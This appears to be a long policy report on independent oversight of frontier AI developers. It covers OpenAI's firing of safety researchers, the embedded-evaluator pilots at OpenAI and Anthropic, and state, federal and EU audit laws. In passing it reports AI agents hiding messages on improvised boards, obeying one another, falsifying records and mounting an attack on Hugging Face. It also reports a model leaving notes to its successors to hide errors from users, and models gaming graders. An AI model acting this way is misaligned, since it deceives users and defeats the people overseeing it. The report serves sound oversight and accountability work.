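OpenAI rejects this version. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length, the company said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say what the information was and declined to argue the matter in public.

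The public evidence does not settle who is right. The timing looks suspicious, but employees who deal with outsiders every day have more chances than their colleagues both to break a confidentiality rule and to annoy their managers. All three had publicly voiced alarm while working at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Korbak as saying that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. But the company fired three prominent safety researchers at once and, by Korbak's account, gave him nothing in writing.

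OpenAI's history makes its staff less likely to give it the benefit of the doubt. In 2024 it reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* also reported that Daniel Kokotajlo gave up shares when he left so that he could criticise the company. He later told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

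The dismissals could have the same effect even if they were justified. Employees who do not know which conversation went too far can protect themselves only by saying less to everyone outside the company. The three researchers warned of this in their letter and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between those evaluators and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In November it announced its programme of embedded evaluators, so it did not withdraw from outside scrutiny altogether.

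### Why investigators need employees

Investigators usually need someone to explain documents and transcripts. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the data. One of them helped the team check 18.8 million more files from the message board's storage for hidden messages.

Employees can also point to things an investigator would not think to request. Several told METR that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, before the agreed period began. Another said OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, which might explain why they took instructions from one another. The team's agreement did not allow it to pursue this second lead, but the team was free to report it and did so.

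Whistleblower laws cover only part of this. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If employees can show that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was specific and substantial. A conversation with METR would not qualify, because the law does not list private evaluators as recipients.

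Whistleblower protection is also designed for employees who report wrongdoing. METR mostly needed more ordinary information, such as how somebody had selected a set of transcripts. An employee who answers that question is not accusing anyone and may not know that the answer matters. Staff who speak to evaluators with the company's permission therefore need protection for routine, honest answers, and evaluators can ask for that protection in their agreements with developers.

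### What a company may keep secret

A company has to protect its training methods, any details that could help an attacker, and the privacy of its customers and employees. OpenAI withheld the names of some outside services and certain figures from METR's report, and neither omission seems to have weakened its conclusions much.

Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold information. The public has a strong interest in knowing if a safeguard failed, staff missed a warning or a developer dropped a test with a bad result. A developer can usually disclose such facts without revealing how its models work.

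The harder cases involve genuine secrets that bear directly on safety. OpenAI removed from METR's report some information about how it had trained and used the main model, which could help explain why the agents behaved as they did. A marked redaction can protect such a secret, as in METR's reviews for Anthropic, but the investigator can judge the secret's importance only if employees may discuss it with them. A rule that stops employees from telling a reviewer bound by confidentiality anything they couldn't tell a journalist defeats the purpose of inviting the reviewer.

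A company may still decide which employees speak to a reviewer and which subjects need approval first. It should put those limits in writing before the review begins, so that staff know them before they can be dismissed for breaking them. OpenAI says it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and it could show this by giving a written warning before it dismisses anyone for a conversation with an approved evaluator.

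When a company dismisses such an employee, somebody outside its management should examine the evidence. An independent reviewer could read the confidential file, hear both sides and announce only whether the evidence supports the company's stated reason. This would respect OpenAI's fair point that it should not conduct a personnel dispute in public. The three researchers addressed their letter to several bodies, including the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could commission such a review.

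## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's team reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face and needed three visits to obtain most of the relevant records. An evaluator already working inside the company would have known where to look for them, and might have heard in May about the agents' improvised message boards. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. By early December, one of the organisations OpenAI had chosen was publicly complaining about how little it could see.

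### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved version that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, thinks this is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It points to three weaknesses of such tests:

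- Some of the worst damage could happen inside the company, long before release. A model might start a rogue deployment there, or tamper with the training of its successor.
- The danger often depends as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. An outside tester cannot see whether the company's monitors cover every use, or what staff do after an alert.
- Models can recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

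The Hugging Face attack supports the points about internal use and procedures. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack during an internal test, and staff had missed several warnings. Models' ability to recognise tests is a weaker argument for embedding evaluators, because a model can recognise an insider's test too. But an insider can also compare checkpoints from different stages of training and read records of real work, which a model has less reason to mistake for a test.

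A problem can also appear in training and disappear before release. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised later versions of itself to hide errors from the user. If a developer trained this behavior away, someone who tested only the finished model would not learn that it had existed or which rewards had encouraged it.

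There is some direct evidence that embedding works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a first trial in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. The trial was too small to show how much a larger programme would find, but it does show that an evaluator working inside a company can produce results quickly. Charnock and colleagues also point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

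### What the two companies promised

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most capable models. According to Charnock and colleagues, he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman pledged the same day that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's" in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and using them, and speak directly to employees.

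These phrases are inexact because employees' access varies. A salesperson at OpenAI presumably cannot open the training code, so a company could give an evaluator very little access and still point to some member of staff who has no more. Charnock and colleagues propose a better benchmark, the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers. Under their proposal, evaluators would also get anything else they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse and told them what it was. In October, METR similarly proposed that evaluators have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

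### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It described them as the first phase of a longer programme and said they also supported its commitments under a White House accord.

Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it or its successors. OpenAI asked it to assess four claims:

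1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. This design follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, and each claim could serve as a sub-claim in one. Testing specific claims lets readers see what would count as failure, but nobody has asked Apollo to look for dangers outside the four claims, such as the live servers in the example of model M.

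The claim about internal use illustrates how much access evaluators need. A single attempt at subversion would disprove it, but supporting it requires many records. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 working sessions. An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen sessions has about a 10 percent chance of seeing an attempt. With 30,000 sessions, the chance rises to about 95 percent if the evaluator recognises every attempt. If OpenAI chose the sessions, even a large sample might miss the teams where the problem occurs.

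Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which could lead the two to share assumptions. But their joint research has produced unwelcome results, such as the finding that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users or OpenAI's leaders ask for.

METR has more freedom over its questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of METR's assessment of misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR may set its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, using samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records. OpenAI conceded in a footnote, as Mother Jones reported, that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on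 a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps and possible improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. It said at the outset that this access was not comparable to an employee's.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its staff will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. This is largely what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work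 may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not amount to a fourth independent check.

### The rules of access and publication

Apollo has described its terms in some detail, so they can be compared with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues.

| | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Continuous |
| Scope | Agreed claims, models and periods | At least three areas: monitoring of AI agents, security controls on them, and alignment |
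| Information | OpenAI may withhold it for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable | Whatever a comparable employee can see, with reasons for any refusal |
| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised. Apollo may suggest names | The staff relevant to the assessment |
| Reports | Two | A detailed public report at least every quarter |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | A narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator keeps editorial control |

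Apollo's team must also work on OpenAI's computers, and staff must log formal conversations, according to *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), an article about the dispute in the Argentine news outlet Infobae. These are ordinary precautions against theft, but the log also shows OpenAI which employees said what, and that may make some of them more guarded.

The publication terms are a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) printed excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval for every publication, and OpenAI treated both their work and the contract terms as confidential. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had needed to approve its post evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo's terms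 bar OpenAI from redacting a finding because it is unfavourable, which addresses the worst feature of that arrangement, but OpenAI can still remove much of the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

Any such agreement also needs a way to settle disagreements over access or redaction. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior safety employee accountable for the developer's response and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, then eventually to a government body if that fails. At OpenAI, the oversight body could be the Safety and Security Committee. An internal committee can act quickly and read everything, but it belongs to one of the two parties. An arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance would be more credible in a dispute about what the public may read.

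Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest. In September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set minimum conditions for a "meaningfully independent" evaluator. Frontier developers should not own or govern it, it should do no other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. OpenAI says it offers all its outside testers compensation, which some decline, and never ties payment to results. The condition about other business is the hardest for outsiders to check, so evaluators should publish a list of their contracts with developers.

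Cooling-off periods restrict where evaluators may work for some time after an assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect intellectual property, since an evaluator who had seen OpenAI's training methods would be valuable to a competitor. They could also protect the evaluation if they covered jobs at the developer under review, because an evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to be lenient. But long restrictions would deter applicants in a field with few specialists.

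### One employee's warning

Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

In a hypothetical case, an authorised OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch in the second month that the monitor for internal AI agents stopped working for ten days in October, and that nobody went back to check the records. The lack of alerts in those ten days therefore does not support the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

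Apollo's best option is to look for the ten-day gap in the monitoring records. If it finds that the software scanned no sessions on those days, it no longer has to rely on the engineer's word. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove technical details, but not to remove any mention of the gap because it is embarrassing. The public then learns that monitoring failed for ten days and that Apollo's conclusion does not cover those days.

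If Apollo cannot access the records, it can ask OpenAI for an attestation. This takes time, but it protects OpenAI if an employee has misremembered, and it makes the answer an official company statement. The request may also lead OpenAI to check, as METR's questions about the chain of thought led Anthropic to do. If OpenAI confirms the outage, the public learns of it.

OpenAI may also decline. Apollo can then say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. For example, Apollo might write that it could not determine whether monitoring had covered the whole period because OpenAI would not confirm a relevant fact. Readers would know that information was missing without learning what the engineer had said.

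How much readers could infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose it declines one in ten requests about harmless facts and six in ten about embarrassing ones. A refusal is then six times as likely if the fact is embarrassing, and a reader who began with even odds should be about 86 percent confident that it is. If OpenAI declined six in ten requests of both kinds, readers would learn nothing from a refusal. A company with something to hide could therefore protect itself by refusing often. Apollo could counter this by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many it received.

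The outcome is worse if the engineer is not on the approved list. Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio reported. An engineer who knows this may say nothing, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals in October. Apollo would not know what to look for, OpenAI would have nothing to refuse, and the report would contain no trace of the outage. The attestation rule is reasonable once a fact has reached the evaluator. OpenAI could help facts reach the evaluator by giving all staff standing permission to tell embedded evaluators about safety problems in confidence.

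### Criticism of the access, and OpenAI's reply

Many researchers said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, where staff discuss their work.

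Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. It also objected that OpenAI had set different terms for each organisation, but this is not a fault in itself, because a study of a model's internals needs different material from a review of test methods. The approval of individual team members is more troubling because, although a company has good reason to check evaluators for security risks, it could also use this power to exclude a persistent critic.

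Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the company by saying it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request statements about things they have learned informally.

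Industry standards are missing, but their absence explains little. OpenAI did not need one to give evaluators the access Altman had already described, and both METR and Charnock and colleagues had published detailed proposals before the announcement. Security and intellectual property are better reasons for caution. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedded evaluators pose a greater risk to trade secrets than remote testers do, partly because they come across secrets by accident. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work and limiting what they can take off site. OpenAI already requires Apollo to work on OpenAI's computers, which reduces the risk of showing Apollo each additional document.

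Slack is a harder case because its messages contain private matters and commercial plans unrelated to safety, and a company could fairly refuse to open all of them. But an evaluator could also learn from them that staff had noticed a problem and decided to carry on. Charnock and colleagues list messaging channels among the sources evaluators might use. A sensible compromise would give evaluators access to the channels where staff discuss safety incidents and monitoring, and let them request searches of other channels. OpenAI's argument for secrecy applies much less to the safety channels.

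### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot. Its reports will list the questions it could not assess. It may also explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Unless an evaluator has the right to describe publicly the limits on its access, readers cannot tell whether it searched thoroughly or was hardly allowed to search, since in either case it could truthfully report that it found no subversion. Under the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, the agreement itself was confidential, so an evaluator who thought its access inadequate could complain only to OpenAI. Public disclosure would let others judge whether the limits are justified and see whether the developer responds.

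In early December, while the pilot was still under way, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the promised access. He said OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation to cover only part of the training of a single model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented what was only the initial access. According to Chen, the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during negotiations.

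Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. How much the limited access matters depends on the claim being assessed. Records from one reinforcement learning run can show whether that run rewarded subversion, and perhaps whether the reasoning behind it was detectable, but they show little about how models behave when OpenAI's staff use them for ordinary work. Chen's description also matches the run that OpenAI had assigned to METR. If it is the same run, two of the four assessors are examining it, which helps to confirm findings about that run but leaves other models unexamined.

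By Longino's standard, Chen's reply was partial uptake. He gave specific information about the access and left room for more, which is better than a bare denial. But OpenAI did not say which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate or explain why one run would be enough to assess all four claims. Apollo's complaint was also incomplete. Infobae reported that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could not tell what the limit on access was. Apollo could have listed the records it needed for each claim and marked those it had received.

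Chen's complaint about timing deserves some sympathy, because a company that expects every negotiation to become public may invite fewer evaluators. But the pilot lasts only four months, and if Apollo had waited for its final report, the public would have learned of the narrow scope too late for OpenAI to fix it within the pilot. OpenAI may still widen the access, since Chen called it initial and Apollo planned its work in two stages.

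A right to speak does not oblige the developer to change anything or give reasons. OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss, a model with published weights. It asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the worst that attackers could do with the model. It then changed the method, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a similar response after every embedded assessment, with a plan for the changes they accept and regular progress reports. OpenAI could commit to this before Apollo's reports appear.

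### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic chose a much larger partner, Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments use AI. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. The deal is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported in September that Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators within weeks, and that Accenture would offer similar services to other developers.

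Size is an advantage here. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC (2026), and could hardly keep evaluators inside several companies all year. Amodei also committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, whereas Apollo's pilot lasts four months. However, outsiders can hold OpenAI to Apollo's published terms. Anthropic announced its partnership before settling many details, and acknowledged that no standard existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Its promise that they can give the public "a more informed account of benefits and risks" does not establish whether they may publish a finding over the company's objection.

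Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It justified this by citing the importance and urgency of the task, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The researchers' letter would not rule out such a fee, because it excludes only payment that depends on the findings. Its condition about other significant business is harder for Accenture to meet, because the consultancy makes money when its clients adopt AI. A harsh report on Anthropic's models could make those clients hesitate, so Accenture has a commercial interest in reassuring them even if Anthropic never pressures it.

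Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to try out parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. This would avoid the fee, but some critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. They include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address personal ties, which are common in such a small field. Using both Accenture and METR would help, since a consultancy and a safety nonprofit are unlikely to share the same bias.

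Pooled or government funding would remove Anthropic's power to stop paying an evaluator whose report it disliked. But the company would still decide whether to let that evaluator into the building, and it could still end a voluntary arrangement.

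## Auditors under law and the state as challenger

Developers can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation, but they must comply with a legal duty. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reported. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September, and a bill before Congress would go further than either state. These laws also determine who counts as a proper challenger, which developers have mostly decided themselves.

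On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

### Five sets of rules

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. From 2028, an auditor must check every year whether the company complies with the Act and with its own framework.

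California's SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, private auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the criteria. The companion law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law.

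Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessments by federally licensed verification organisations. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, puts the thresholds at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with some exceptions.

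| Rules | Who qualifies | Who approves them | Who pays | What the public sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Competent auditors with experience of using frontier safety experts. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Nobody. The developer chooses | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
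| California SB 813 | Auditors with technical expertise who are independent of the company they assess | The Government Operations Agency | The assessed company may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The agency's criteria. The law does not require publication of findings about a company | The law requires nothing of the company |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who register and follow rules on independence and competence | The same agency registers them but does not endorse them | The audited company may pay reasonable fees | The auditor's registration details. The audit report goes to the company | The law requires nothing of the company |
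| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Technically qualified organisations independent of the AI industry | The federal government | Probably the developer, since verifiers would compete in a market | Developers' reports on their models and safety incidents | The Secretary of Commerce can restrict a model if catastrophe is imminent |
| EU Code of Practice | Skilled evaluators with good security who agree to protect confidential information | Nobody. The developer explains its choice to the EU's AI Office | The Code does not say | Summaries of the developer's reports, where the public needs them to assess or reduce risk | The developer must take it into account. The EU can investigate and fine breaches of the AI Act |

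Under SB 813, hiring a verification organisation is voluntary, as the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* acknowledges. The law's main incentive is that a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive proof, that it behaved properly.

### What the auditor judges

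An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied, largely with promises the company wrote itself. Suppose a developer's framework states that a human will review every code change its model makes. An auditor who finds that humans reviewed every change can report compliance, even if the model also runs commands on live servers and the framework doesn't cover those commands.

The Act gives the auditor one way to challenge the safety case itself. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit checks compliance with this rule. An auditor who learned that a risk report had left out an important failed test could therefore report a violation. But the Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest developer with a mistaken safety case would usually pass.

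The FRONTIER Act would require more of its verifiers, who would have to determine whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports this requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. Judging whether protocols are rigorous enough is much closer to challenging a safety case than checking compliance is. It is also harder, because experts disagree about both the size of the risk and how much of it is acceptable.

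The federal bill could also weaken oversight in the short term. It would override state laws that impose new audit duties on AI developers, according to BillTrack50, another legislative tracker. If Congress passed it in this form, it could displace the Illinois audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit.

Another weakness of the Illinois law is that the annual audit may come months after a model's release. With each new model, the developer must publish a report and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The EU Code makes outside evaluation part of the model's assessment, so the results can affect the decision to release it.

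The Code's exceptions limit this advantage. A developer may skip outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one it has already assessed. It may also do so if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer has to justify either exception to the AI Office, but it makes the first judgement about similarity itself, and the search may often fail because there are so few evaluators.

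### After a bad finding

The Illinois auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the company publishes. The company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. When the company publishes the audit report, it may remove trade secrets and details that threaten security, but it must describe each removal and justify it as far as secrecy allows.

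The state may see little more than the public does, because the Act gives the attorney general access to the audit report on request but subject to the same redactions. The attorney general, who enforces the law, may therefore need a subpoena or a lawsuit to read the auditor's full reasons.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The higher penalty is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.006 percent for one with $50 billion. The larger company has more to fear from a published report that it broke its own safety rules than from the fine.

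Under the Act, the auditor must explain any serious breach and may recommend improvements, but the audit provisions do not require the company to adopt the recommendations or give reasons for refusing. A simple fix would be for legislators to require the company to publish a reply to each recommendation alongside the report.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier is more likely to find a serious gap that may matter in a year than an imminent risk. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close such gaps early.

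### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can describe anything from a week of using a chatbot to years of work inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

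The levels differ in how much an auditor can see and how much they must take on trust. Relevant access includes a model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to the invented model M.

| Level | Access and trust | What the auditor of M might do |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Enough to assess a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company. This is the best of current practice | Repeat the test with human reviewers, but accept the company's word that every change goes through the staged release |
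| AAL-2 | More non-public information about the whole company, and less reliance on its statements | Interview engineers, compare their answers with release records, and discover that staff skip the staged release for urgent repairs |
| AAL-3 | Access across all relevant systems and processes, with few untested assumptions | Follow how the company uses M everywhere, including on live servers |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Establish independently that the records are genuine and that nobody has withheld any |

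Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible at present. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the difficulty of reaching them, since AI agents had falsified some of the records that OpenAI gave METR. Even an honest company could therefore unknowingly hand over false records.

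The Illinois law does not mention these levels. Its phrase "reasonably necessary" could support a thorough AAL-2 audit or a thin AAL-1 audit, depending on who interprets it. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by naming a minimum level.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. An auditor might approve M on the condition that it has no access to live servers, and the approval would end the day an engineer gave M access. An annual audit without such conditions could mislead customers for most of a year.

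The proposal has many co-authors from organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each co-author wrote or reviewed only some of it and does not necessarily endorse the rest. These organisations' interest is a reason to examine the claim that the world needs a large auditing industry, but it has little bearing on the proposal's rating scale, which would also expose weak audits by their members.

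### The auditor's fee

Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on an audit's result. This removes the most direct financial pressure on the auditor, who still wants to be hired again the next year.

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, senior partners worried about Enron's accounting discussed whether to keep it as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. When Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, the firm removed him from Enron work.

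Enron admitted that it had overstated years of profits and went bankrupt in December 2001. Employees of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had lost its clients. Enron had not needed to tie any payment to a favourable audit, because Andersen knew it could lose Enron's business.

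Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The act also made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the audited company still pays. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded by compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers.

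California's AB 1405 borrowed some of these ideas. Auditors may not examine their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who, within the past year, had an important role at the company in the subject being audited. An earlier version barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped this rule, so an auditor can write a lenient report and seek a job there as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. None of these rules would forbid Anthropic from paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluation.

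A further step is to pay auditors from a pooled fund. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a version of this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists reported that these auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that broke the legal limit, and that the factories they audited cut their pollution.

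This is strong evidence that the usual arrangement corrupts audits and that a different one can help. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that pooling the money would work on its own. An engineer can also check an auditor's smoke reading by measuring again the next day, while nobody has an equally simple way to check whether an auditor was too lenient on a safety case.

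Developers could pay into a pool for AI audits without much burden. If their combined annual revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1 percent contribution would raise $100 million a year. An independent body would also have to assign the auditors, because developers that chose their own could favour lenient ones. Tax funding would separate auditors from developers even more clearly, but a government that wanted fast AI growth could cut the auditors' budget after an unwelcome report.

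Groups that refuse developers' money currently rely on philanthropy. This funding can also introduce bias if donors already believe that AI is very dangerous or have ties to a developer. If the groups published a list of their donors, readers could at least take that possible bias into account.

### A small field

METR has fewer than 50 staff and roughly $71 million in funding commitments, which is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for inspecting an industry whose largest companies each earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Most universities and small nonprofits could not have paid for the $400,000 of computing that OpenAI gave METR for the Hugging Face investigation.

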